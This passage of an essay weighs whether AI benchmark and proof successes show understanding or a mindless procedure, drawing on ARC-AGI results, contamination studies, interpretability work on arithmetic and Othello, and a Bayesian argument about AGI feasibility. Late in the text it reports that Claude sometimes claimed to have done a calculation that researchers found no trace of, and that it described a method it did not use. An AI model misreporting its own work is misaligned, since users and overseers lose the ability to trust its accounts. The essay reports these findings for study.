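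Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Pro, a replacement benchmark designed to reduce contamination, on which leading models scored only about 23 percent when it came out. They conceded that its tasks were also longer and harder. This evidence has since weakened. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. It also estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, and withdraws OpenAI's earlier advice to use them. A score of 80.3 percent is about 587 tasks. OpenAI's lower count of 200 broken tasks leaves 531 sound ones, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Some of the hidden tests are so weak that incomplete fixes pass, which may explain most of these passes, and memory or lucky guesses may explain others. The 80.3 percent score is therefore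 weak evidence for either side.

Experimenters can avoid the uncertainty by putting the facts into the model themselves. In *Memorization ≠ Understanding*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ten small open models on 5,000 descriptions of 500 invented facts. In one, the film director Paxton presented a new movie concept to the producer Helen and the actor Blake. Given the start of a sentence from the training set, the models completed it word for word 76 to 87 percent of the time. But when they had to complete a sentence about who filled a role, such as one missing the director's name at the end, they were exactly right only 10 to 24 percent of the time. The unfamiliar format was part of the trouble, since training on some of these role sentences raised the range to 16 to 31 percent.

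So a model can store a sentence without being able to use most of the information in it. Ma and colleagues can be more certain of this than anyone who studies a commercial model, because they know exactly what their models had memorised. But the largest had 14 billion parameters, and results improved with size, so the experiment shows that this happens without showing how common it is in the models people now argue about.

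### Changing the question

If a system has stored the answer to one question, it should get a slightly changed version of the question wrong. Ananya describes an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to add 27 and 62 in base nine, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. In ordinary arithmetic the sum is 89, but in base nine both columns reach exactly nine and the answer is 100. The model did better than chance at such sums but much worse than in base ten, as one would expect if it had partly learned a method and partly learned the usual answers. Dziri and her colleagues inspected each step of models' long multiplications and found that a model could give the right product after intermediate steps that were completely wrong.

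In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give a general account of why an exam can work for people and fail for machines. People misunderstand a concept in only a few, consistent ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake.

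An interpretation f of a concept assigns 1 to every example it counts as valid and 0 to every other. Let f* be the correct interpretation, and F the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which any f in F that agrees with f* on all of S must be f* itself. A person who answers every question in S correctly therefore understands the concept. This inference may fail for a machine, because a machine may have an interpretation outside F that matches f* on every question in S but differs from it on other examples. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Catherine the Great's minister Potemkin is said to have built.

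"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could use the concepts they could define. The models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. With the concepts they had defined correctly, the models failed 40 percent of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. They were wrong roughly 27 percent of the time when judging whether an example was valid, a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. In one exchange, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a line that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

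These results count heavily against taking a good definition as proof of understanding, since a procedure that repeats textbooks would produce the same pattern of success and failure. However, the experiment lacks results from people who did the same tasks. People who can define a sonnet often can't write one, and Mancoridis and colleagues answer this worry only with examples of mistakes they think no competent person would make. They also had the same seven models and two others classify examples that each model had produced itself. On the scale where 1 means guessing, GPT-4o's inconsistency was 0.64 and o3-mini's was 0.03, so at least this kind of inconsistency was far from universal even in early 2025.

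The argument also applies to mistakes, which sceptics tend to overlook. If machines can misunderstand things in ways people never do, then a mistake that would show total ignorance in a person needn't show it in a machine. Inferring a mindless procedure from a silly error relies on human patterns just as much as inferring understanding from a good exam result.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

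*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) reports a large experiment that can be used to check this against current models. The team wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the logic. At least one of the models the team used while writing a question had to get it wrong. The team then tested 18 models without tools, giving each model every question six times.

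The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it were asked each of the four questions in a family four times. On that measure the same five averaged 85.8 percent, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6 percent, although it answered more than two thirds of individual questions correctly.

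The errors behind the gap between 97 and 86 percent don't fit very well with the view that the models answer without understanding. A model that lacked the ability a family tests should fail most of the family's four questions, but among the twelve best models, between 61 and 85 percent of the imperfect families had an error on only one. Also, 73 percent of wrong answers came from misreading a picture, which has little bearing on whether a model reasons without understanding about what it sees.

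People made mistakes too. Four people answered each of the 136 original questions with pen and paper, and 90.8 percent of their answers were correct, even though the team had discarded any question that more than one of the four got wrong. The best models therefore did better than a typical person on a single try. The reviewer blamed the people themselves for 244 of the 248 errors on the final and discarded questions. Three of four people, for example, named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened, but that mistake doesn't show that they understand nothing about treaties.

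In about 8 percent of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the problem and missed the change, for instance by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition was different. This is more direct evidence about method, because a system that matches questions to stored ones behaves this way. Such errors make up less than one percent of all attempts, but most of the questions have no famous version to fall back on, so the tendency may be stronger than that figure suggests.

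The other finding concerns the reasoning that models write before they answer. When the team reduced the effort setting of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its sixteen-answer score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent on pictures. A system that simply retrieved its answers would gain little from extra reasoning, so the model was probably working out its answers to the symbolic questions.

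Success on the exam is fairly convincing evidence that a system isn't using a stored list of answers, since the team wrote the questions from scratch and has kept 432 of them private. But the system could still be using a narrow routine for each type of question. A program that counts letters mechanically would pass every variant of a letter-counting question, because the variants are designed to keep the task the same.

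### Skill that money can buy

To reveal whether a system is just a collection of narrow routines, a test needs tasks that nobody prepared the system for. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) builds a definition of intelligence around this idea, distinguishing skill at a task from efficiency in acquiring skills. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a task, even if the system can do nothing else. On Chollet's definition, a system is more intelligent if it gains more skill, over a wider range of tasks, from the same prior knowledge and experience.

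This explains why chess skill is good evidence of general ability in a person but poor evidence of it in Deep Blue. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using a general ability they could have used to learn many other things. Deep Blue did not learn chess this way. Chollet concludes that no skill at any single task demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is to learn new skills across a broad range. He also thinks people who complain about the AI effect confuse the intelligence researchers used to make a chess program with the program itself.

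Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few input grids, each paired with the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. The puzzles require no language and no knowledge of the world beyond basics such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects. Every puzzle is different, so memorised answers shouldn't help.

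But search helped a good deal. According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), the early solvers used a special language of grid operations, such as rotating a shape or filling a region. They tried chains of operations until one reproduced all the examples, then applied that chain to the new input. A hundred operations make only 100 million chains of four, few enough for a computer to try. The best entry in the first competition, in 2020, solved 20 percent of the hidden puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that all the entries together solved 49 percent, mostly by variations of this brute-force search. *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* (2025) quotes Chollet as saying that, with the right language, brute-force search through programs could reach human level.

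That is a striking concession about premise 1 from the test's designer. It also shows how much depends on the language, since whoever chooses the hundred operations has already worked out what sort of rules the puzzles use. Roitblat imagines an even more extreme case, in which people label every grid pattern with its rule and the machine only reports their labels. Nobody could do this, because a full-sized grid of 30 by 30 cells in ten colours can be filled in 10^900 ways. But a company could still generate a great many similar puzzles and train a model on them, and nobody could tell from the score alone whether it had.

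The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025 and was meant to be harder to solve by search. It left out puzzles that brute force had solved and added ones with several interacting rules, or with long sequences in which each step depends on the last. These require longer chains of operations, and with a hundred operations to choose from, there are already 10^20 possible chains of ten. The brute-force program that won in 2020 scored 17.0 percent on the first version and 1.6 percent on the second. OpenAI's o3 fell from 53.0 to 3.0 percent. In 2025, brute force failed on nearly all the new puzzles, but so did nearly every other AI system, although at least two members of the public had solved each puzzle.

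Models caught up within about eighteen months. By the end of 2025, the best commercial model had reached 37.6 percent, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent. Simple enumeration of grid programs can't plausibly explain that score, but long practice on similar puzzles might explain part of it.

### Games without instructions

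The third version replaces the puzzles with small games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal, so it has to discover the goal by acting. The score takes into account how many actions the player needs compared with people. A program that tries everything may finish a game eventually, but it will use far too many actions to score well.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on how the model is connected to the game. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and software condenses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game with these two settings turned on. No leading model had got past the first level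 of that game in the standard setup.

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation gives both scores for a model released in September 2026. The table puts these beside earlier results and ARC Prize's scores for two models from November, in percent:

| System | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3, standard | Version 3, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning program search of 2020 | 17.0 | 1.6 | – | – |
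| o3 (medium), 2025 | 53.0 | 3.0 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | – | – | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 98.5 | 95.8 | – | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 98.5 | 93.8 | – | 97.7 |

Which column matters depends on the question. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet considers it unfair to use software that someone built for this benchmark or that contains knowledge of its format, but fair to use general settings available to every customer. This seems the right rule for premise 2, because software written for the games could supply a person's understanding of them. Letting a model keep its own reasoning supplies no information about the games, and a person who forgot everything except a page of notes after each move would also do worse.

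In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded, and says brute-force approaches still do. So the model did not succeed by blind trial and error inside the game. The foundation also published some of the model's notes, which record objects, rules and plans in a compact shorthand that the model invented as it played. One would expect notes like these from a player that had worked out how the game operates.

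In another experiment, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own programs. It first wrote a program to find routes through a maze with guards, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. The route-finder may well have been a mindless search, like the one that lays dominoes. But the model had to discover how the maze worked before it could write the program, and to notice when its account of the maze was wrong. Using a mindless tool doesn't make the whole performance mindless, just as using a calculator doesn't mean an accountant can't understand money.

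The actions don't measure how much a model practised beforehand. It may have learned from thousands of games somewhat like these, and by Chollet's own definition that experience should count against its efficiency. The games are also small and fixed, and people designed their goals. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation and is "not claiming that it is AGI".

### Problems nobody had solved

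Nobody can have stored the answer to a question that no one had ever answered. In 2025, Roitblat in effect proposed a test using such questions. He wrote that existing models could repeat insights that people had published but could not solve insight problems with no known answer, which he said a general intelligence would need to do. He borrowed a comparison from the psychologists Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, in which a person looking for a diamond in a dark room can keep groping along the floor or stop and look for the light switch.

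Since then, models have solved many such problems. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that a network has a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice, provided that no single link's removal would cut off part of the network. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026. Kelly and colleagues cite it as a formalisation of the generalised hypothesis, which covers a family of functions related to the one Riemann studied.

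Besides ruling out recall, such a proof can't be text that merely sounds like mathematics, because Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Kelly and colleagues also cite formally verified progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

The models were trained on a great deal of mathematics, and some of these problems may have needed only a new combination of published methods, which limits the evidence. But combining methods in a new way to solve a problem that experts had worked on for decades takes much more than looking something up, and human mathematicians also build most of their proofs from known methods.

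The sceptic's better reply is that a machine can find solutions by search. If it can check a solution, it can generate candidates and check each one until one passes. In principle this works for every theorem that has a proof in Lean, because a program can generate all possible texts in order of length and run the checker on each. The program doesn't need to understand the theorem, so premise 1 is true of every such theorem, in the same thin sense in which it is true of conversation.

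Nobody could run this program for long enough. An alphabet of 50 characters allows about 10^1699 texts of just 1,000 characters, more than the number of conversations on Block's list, and the Riemann proof runs to 17.4 million lines. Blind search through texts is therefore no more feasible than a complete list of replies. The sceptic needs a search that skips nearly all texts and tries only the promising ones.

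For some problems, a fairly simple search might be enough. Refuting a conjecture, for example, may take only a single number or network that violates it, and a program can often test millions of candidates quickly. Such a search can't explain the Riemann proof, though, because the hypothesis covers infinitely many cases and no program could test them all. A sceptic who says that the models found the proof by searching must mean that they searched through possible proofs.

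A search through proofs has to choose among an enormous number of possible next steps, and some useful ones rely on ideas the problem doesn't mention. The short solution of the mutilated chessboard depends on colours, so if the problem describes only squares and dominoes, a searcher has to introduce colours or something equivalent to find it. Whatever guides a successful search must therefore be very good at suggesting ideas as well as following rules. It might do this because it understands the subject, or because it has learned an immense number of patterns about which moves tend to help in which situations. The finished proof looks the same in either case. Mathematicians could learn more by dropping one of the theorem's assumptions and asking the model which part of the proof fails and whether anything can replace it. A model with a rich enough store of patterns might also answer correctly,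 and at some point it becomes hard to say how having such a store differs from understanding the subject.

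## What has been found inside trained networks

It can be hard to tell a network that has stored enough patterns from one that understands the subject by looking only at their answers. But researchers can also record every number a network computes on its way to an answer. They can then try to find out whether it used stored answers, a collection of rules of thumb, or a procedure that fits the structure of the task. This is the most direct evidence available about premise 2. Much of the detailed work is on addition, because people know several ways of adding and can recognise them in a network.

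### How researchers read a network

Each layer of a language model produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for each word or piece of a word. To learn whether the activations contain some piece of information, such as whether a sum is even, researchers train a simple program called a probe to guess it from the activations alone. If the probe guesses correctly on new examples, the activations contain the information, but the network may not be using it. So researchers also switch off some of the activations and see which answers go wrong, or copy activations from one question into another and see whether the answer changes as they predicted. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers found a pattern of activity that appears when a text or picture concerns the Golden Gate Bridge. When they raised this pattern to ten times its usual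 maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, explains why a probe isn't enough to show that a network represents something. He says an internal state represents something when four conditions hold: the state carries information about the thing, the system can use that information, using it makes the system's behaviour reliable, and the state is part of the mechanism behind the behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, and also about the ink at the factory that printed it. Someone who finds their way with the map uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. A probe tests only the first condition, and researchers need interventions to test the rest.

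### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small one-layer network to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding on a clock whose hours run from 0 to 112. For example, 55 plus 71 gives 13, because 126 is 13 more than a full turn. There are 12,769 possible questions, and the network trained on 30 percent of them. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest, as it would if it had only memorized answers. After around 10,000 passes through the training questions, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

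By then the network was adding by rotation:

1. It turns each number into an angle, with 113 making a full circle. 55 becomes 175.2 degrees and 71 becomes 226.2 degrees.
2. It adds the angles. The total is 401.4 degrees, which is the same position as 41.4 degrees.
3. It gives every possible answer a score, the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the total. The cosine is 1 when the difference is zero and smaller otherwise. The angle for 13 is 41.4 degrees, so 13 gets the highest score.

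The network represents angles by their sines and cosines and combines them using formulas taught in school, such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

One circle isn't precise enough, because 12 is only 3.2 degrees from the right answer, 13, and scores 0.998. The network therefore does the same calculation on five circles at once, where the numbers go round 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as fast. The right answer scores 1 on each circle, or 5 in total. If the circles are weighted equally, 12 and 14 each total about −2.

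The interventions strongly support this account. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, and when they removed all the others, it did slightly better than before. They also found that the general method developed gradually while the network was still failing on new questions, and that the sudden improvement came when training removed the memorised answers. Training removed them because it penalised large parameters, which favours compact methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a theory that the two methods compete, with the penalty favouring the more efficient one. The theory correctly predicted that a network could also revert from the general method to memorised answers.

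If "mindless procedure" means recalling stored answers, Premise 2 was therefore true of this network early in training and false later, although the network scored 100 percent on its training questions at both times.

### Rules of thumb in language models

That network only did addition, whereas a language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text and may learn it differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four language models and concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised sums.

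In Llama3-8B, one neuron responds whenever the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes all the numbers in that range more likely. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. Each neuron slightly supports many numbers, and for 226 − 68 the model answers 158 because that number gets the most combined support. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into rules like these. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the questions it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 percent. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer.

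Slightly more rule neurons applied to the questions the model got wrong than to those it got right, but they supported the right answer less strongly. Nikankin and colleagues had expected wrong answers to come from questions that too few rules covered. They also point out that people chose the categories of rules, and that these models process a number like 226 as a single symbol. The column method taught in school needs separate digits, so a model that processes digits one at a time might work differently.

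Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models and a successor to a third, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that the models place numbers on a kind of spiral that combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add, a model combines the positions of the two numbers into the position of their sum, much as the small network did with angles. To test this, they replaced one model's activations for a number with values calculated from the spiral. The calculated values had about 86 percent as much effect on the model's preference for the right answer as the original activations for addition, and 66 percent as much for multiplying by 1.5, so the spiral is probably an incomplete description.

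The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds when a sum ends in 5 follows a rule of thumb, and it also marks a position on a circle that repeats every 10. The rule reflects real arithmetic, because the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers added. So "heuristic" makes some of these rules sound cruder than they are. Nikankin and colleagues can reply that the circles are only part of the mechanism, and that a model with a sound method for adding shouldn't make so many mistakes. GPT-J, which both groups studied, got almost a fifth of sums wrong when adding numbers below 100.

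### What 2026 added

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. They had expected it to count round a circle, because it represents the months in one. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in one layer, do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

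Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account by the company where several of the researchers worked, goes through 6 + 8 circle by circle. On the circle of 2, both numbers are at position 0, so the sum is at 0. On the circle of 5, they are at 1 and 3, so the sum is at 4. On the circle of 10, the sum, 14, is at 4. These three circles determine only the last digit, and larger circles distinguish 14 from 4 or 24.

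Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying activations between questions. When they copied activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied activations from a month question into an ordinary sum, the model printed the total from the month question, such as 14, in more than 60 percent of cases, though sometimes with 100 added. The model often names the wrong month when the count passes December, but it has usually added correctly. When they copied activations into a sum from questions the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", it printed the right total 63 percent of the time.

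Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, gave the same model 1,074 month questions. It got every one right when the total was 12 or less, but only 36.3 percent overall. The interventions suggest that in many cases the model adds correctly and then fails to convert the total into a month. Someone who saw only the answers might reasonably conclude instead that it had memorised the easy cases.

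Todd and colleagues then trained the model to place its numbers more exactly on the circles, without rewarding it for right answers. Its score rose to 73.3 percent, compared with 71.9 percent after the best ordinary training on correct answers, so the circles seem to matter. But when they copied the improved circles into the original model, its score rose only from 36.3 to 37.3 percent, so the training must have changed something else that the account leaves out.

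Other networks may add differently. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) analysed 44 small models and found that those trained only on addition all learned the same, almost perfect method. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), however, found that models can represent numbers similarly but use them quite differently. In some networks trained to add from scratch, the method depended on which standard program adjusted their parameters.

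### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the steps by which one of the company's commercial models answers short questions. The method, which *Circuit Tracing* describes, replaces parts of the model with more readable parts that imitate them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, report that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers by parallel paths. For 36 + 59 it works as follows:

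1. One path estimates the size of the answer. It treats the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60 and puts the sum near 92.
2. Meanwhile, another path looks at the last digits, 6 and 9. A memorised table of one-digit sums gives an answer ending in 5.
3. The model combines the two results. The only number ending in 5 within five of 92 is 95.

The estimate is rough, since 36 and 60 actually make 96, but it only needs to be close enough to pick out the right multiple of ten.

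The second step is a lookup. Levesque's pamphlet for the person who couldn't add also contained a table of one-digit sums, and most people who can add have memorised one. A table of a hundred entries helps to answer ten thousand questions here, so a process can include a lookup without being only a lookup.

The model also uses this table outside arithmetic. The part that combines a 6 with a 9 becomes active in a list of astronomical measurements, where the next time listed should end in 5, and in citations of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume 36 came out in 1995. The year before the first volume was 1959, so the model can get the last two digits of the year by adding 36 to 59. When the researchers replaced "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. The table can help date a journal only if something else detects that the date requires addition.

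When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it. A model's description of its method is therefore weak evidence about premise 2, whether it describes reasoning or guessing.

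Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and even those accounts cover a small part of what the model was doing.

### Board positions and orbits

Addition has a short rule, but many other tasks require keeping track of a changing situation. Beckmann and Queloz discuss the best-known test of whether a network does this, which uses the board game Othello. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the list of past moves doesn't directly show who owns each square.

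Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. They held back from training every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and the network still produced legal moves in those games. Their probes could read the board from its activations with error rates as low as 1.7 percent, but only complicated probes worked, so the probe, rather than the network, might have been working out the board. A suitable program could likewise pick out jet streams in a climate model that has no variable for them, and nobody would say that the model understands jet streams.

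Neel Nanda, who had also led the work on modular addition, then worked with other researchers to look for discs belonging to the player about to move and discs belonging to the opponent, instead of black and white discs. Simple probes now recovered the contents of nearly every square. Both teams also altered the network's record of the board, and the network then chose moves that were legal only in the altered position. This meets all of Yetman's conditions, at least for choosing legal moves.

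But the network maintains this board partly by rules of thumb. Researchers later found neurons that update particular squares only when somebody plays A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Others track how far the game has progressed and favour moves common at that stage. Near the end of a game, the network seems to rely less on its board. So a network with a world model may still be a bag of heuristics, since the heuristics may be what updates the model.

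Keyon Vafa and colleagues were more sceptical in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted their later positions very accurately. Then they trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A network that had been relying on Newton's law of gravitation should have learned this easily. Instead, the forces it gave fitted a meaningless formula, which changed with the sample of solar systems. The researchers concluded that the network had learned rules that worked for predicting positions but didn't carry over to other tasks.

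This is good evidence that the network hadn't found Newton's law. It is weaker evidence that the network had found no structure at all, because predicting an orbit doesn't require any idea of force. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and his laws are more than a list of memorised positions. The same study tested networks trained on Othello and found that they tended to treat different positions alike if the same moves were legal in both. These networks may record more of the board than they use when they learn something new.

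### Different kinds of understanding in one system

Findings like these are the evidence for the three levels of understanding that Beckmann and Queloz distinguish:

- **Conceptual understanding**, the lowest, requires a single representation of a thing. Their main evidence is the Golden Gate Bridge pattern, which responds to descriptions in different languages as well as to pictures.
- **State-of-the-world understanding** requires facts that the system keeps up to date. Othello-GPT is their example of the updating.
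- **Principled understanding**, the highest, requires a compact rule. The network that adds modulo 113 is their clearest case.

Beckmann and Queloz don't claim that any of this involves experience. They distinguish crystallised understanding, which a network acquires in training, from fluid understanding, the ability to find a new principle when a new problem requires one. The small network has only the crystallised kind, and would need more training to add modulo 109. They thought language models were weak at the fluid kind and cited the models' difficulties with ARC-AGI, but the high scores of 2026 have weakened that evidence.

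Lindsey and colleagues found that the crude methods that survive in a model can work alongside better ones, even within a single answer. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku goes from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced Texas with California in the intermediate step, the model answered Sacramento. But it also has a shortcut that connects Dallas directly with Austin. In other models, researchers have found a mechanism that follows the form of a logical argument, but other mechanisms can override it when the premises sound absurd, so the model may reject a valid argument about, for example, apples being institutions.

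Merullo and colleagues, whom Beckmann and Queloz cite, separated some of these mechanisms. They distinguished parameters that matter for many texts from those that matter for only a few, then removed the second group. This suppressed word-for-word recitation and made the model worse at answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions about a supplied text largely survived. Removing so much recall while leaving reasoning largely intact would be hard if all of a model's successes came from recall.

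Yetman similarly argues that the view of language models as elaborate lookup tables fails in some important cases, where the only workable explanation is that the model represents something and uses the representation. He claims that representations drive part of the behaviour, but leaves open whether having them amounts to thinking or understanding. The usual tests also don't settle every case. A probe can find information that the network ignores, and an intervention can change an answer without revealing the rest of the mechanism, as the copied circles showed.

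### Where the second premise holds

Premise 2 is true of a model that recites a passage, or recalls a published bug fix from the problem's ID number. It may also be true of some answers that look like reasoning. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a problem that required the square root of 0.64, they could see it work out the square root of 64 as an intermediate step. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one.

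The premise is false for the small network after grokking, because it produced its answers with a procedure that uses the structure of addition. It is also false for Llama's month sums if "mindless" means recalling stored answers. A sceptic could widen "mindless" to cover any patchwork of rules, but it would then also cover much of what people do when they estimate a bill or recognise a familiar chess position. The sceptic would also need to explain why rules that follow from the nature of addition are mindless, since the same rules count as arithmetic in a textbook.

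A single model can both memorise answers and use general methods because training rewards correct predictions, however the model makes them. If a phrase appears in thousands of documents, storing it takes little space and works every time. There are too many possible sums to store, so a general method saves space and also works on new ones. Training usually leaves a shortcut in place even after a better method develops, unless a strong penalty discourages keeping it, as happened in the small network. A sceptic therefore has to establish premise 2 for a particular task, and can't infer it from the same model reciting or making up answers elsewhere.

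Nobody has evidence this detailed for the most impressive recent successes. The language models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and the questions they were given can be answered in a few words. The Riemann proof runs to millions of lines, whereas in 2025 Anthropic's researchers needed several hours to make sense of the mechanisms behind a prompt of a few dozen words.

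## When a success changes the probability that AGI is feasible

Nobody knows in detail how the models found the Riemann proof, so nobody can be sure whether premise 2 is true. Premise 3 could be false even if the sceptic is right about the method. The premise is that a mindless procedure is equally likely to succeed whether or not AGI is feasible, so its success has a likelihood ratio of 1. Whether this is true depends on the test and on what else we learn from the success.

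### Three tests

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI is feasible with known methods. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured anything like them.

The first example is an arithmetic exam in which developers enter a pocket calculator. The calculator passes 95 percent of the time whether or not AGI is feasible. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, and a pass leaves the probability that AGI is feasible at 50 percent.

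On other tests, developers sometimes find a general method, meaning one that would carry over to many other tasks. Suppose that a general method always passes, and that developers find one with probability 0.4 if AGI is feasible and 0.1 if it isn't. Otherwise they fall back on a mindless method. Call a test loose if mindless methods pass it half the time. The probability of a pass is then:

- 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70 if AGI is feasible
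- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 if it isn't

Mindless methods might pass a strict test only 5 percent of the time, perhaps because all the questions are new. Replacing 0.5 with 0.05 gives 0.43 and 0.145.

| Test | Chance of a pass if AGI is feasible | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability of feasibility after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator exam | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 50% |
| Loose test | 0.70 | 0.55 | 1.27 | 56% |
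| Strict test | 0.43 | 0.145 | 2.97 | 75% |

An even stricter test wouldn't add much. If mindless methods never passed, the ratio would be 0.4 divided by 0.1, or 4, and the probability would reach 80 percent. This limit depends on how much easier general methods are to find if AGI is feasible, and people disagree about that. Adam Frank's remark that machines were always going to succeed at mathematics implies a ratio close to 1, since a success that was certain either way is no evidence. The result also depends on the starting probability, so someone who gave AGI a 10 percent chance would end up at about 25 percent after the strict test.

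Now suppose a machine passes the loose test, and researchers then inspect it and find that it used a mindless method. The probability of that outcome is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 if AGI is feasible and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 if it isn't. The ratio is two thirds, so the probability of feasibility falls to 40 percent. Premise 3 is therefore false in this example, although the result favours the sceptic. A mindless success counts slightly against AGI because it shows that the developers hadn't found a general method. A failure would have had the same effect, since only the mindless method can fail.

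If the researchers find a general method instead, the probability rises to 80 percent. So when the test is loose, learning how the machine passed changes the probability more than learning that it passed. A sceptic who points out only that the method might have been mindless is justified in assigning a probability of 56 percent, not 40.

### How many tasks need no understanding

The example assumes that mindless methods pass equally often whether or not AGI is feasible. This is doubtful for AGI in the performance sense, which requires a machine to do nearly all the cognitive tasks people can do but lets it use any method. Learning that one task needs no understanding gives people some evidence about how many other tasks need none. If nearly all of them need none, mindless methods might be enough for AGI in this sense.

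Dreyfus nearly made this point in a 1965 footnote about programs that imitate investment bankers. He wrote that the programs had no bearing on artificial intelligence, because they showed only that some human activities are simple and stereotyped enough to formalise. He was probably right that the programs weren't intelligent. But each activity found to be this simple is another task that machines can do without intelligence, and a bank that wants a portfolio may not care whether the program that selects it is intelligent.

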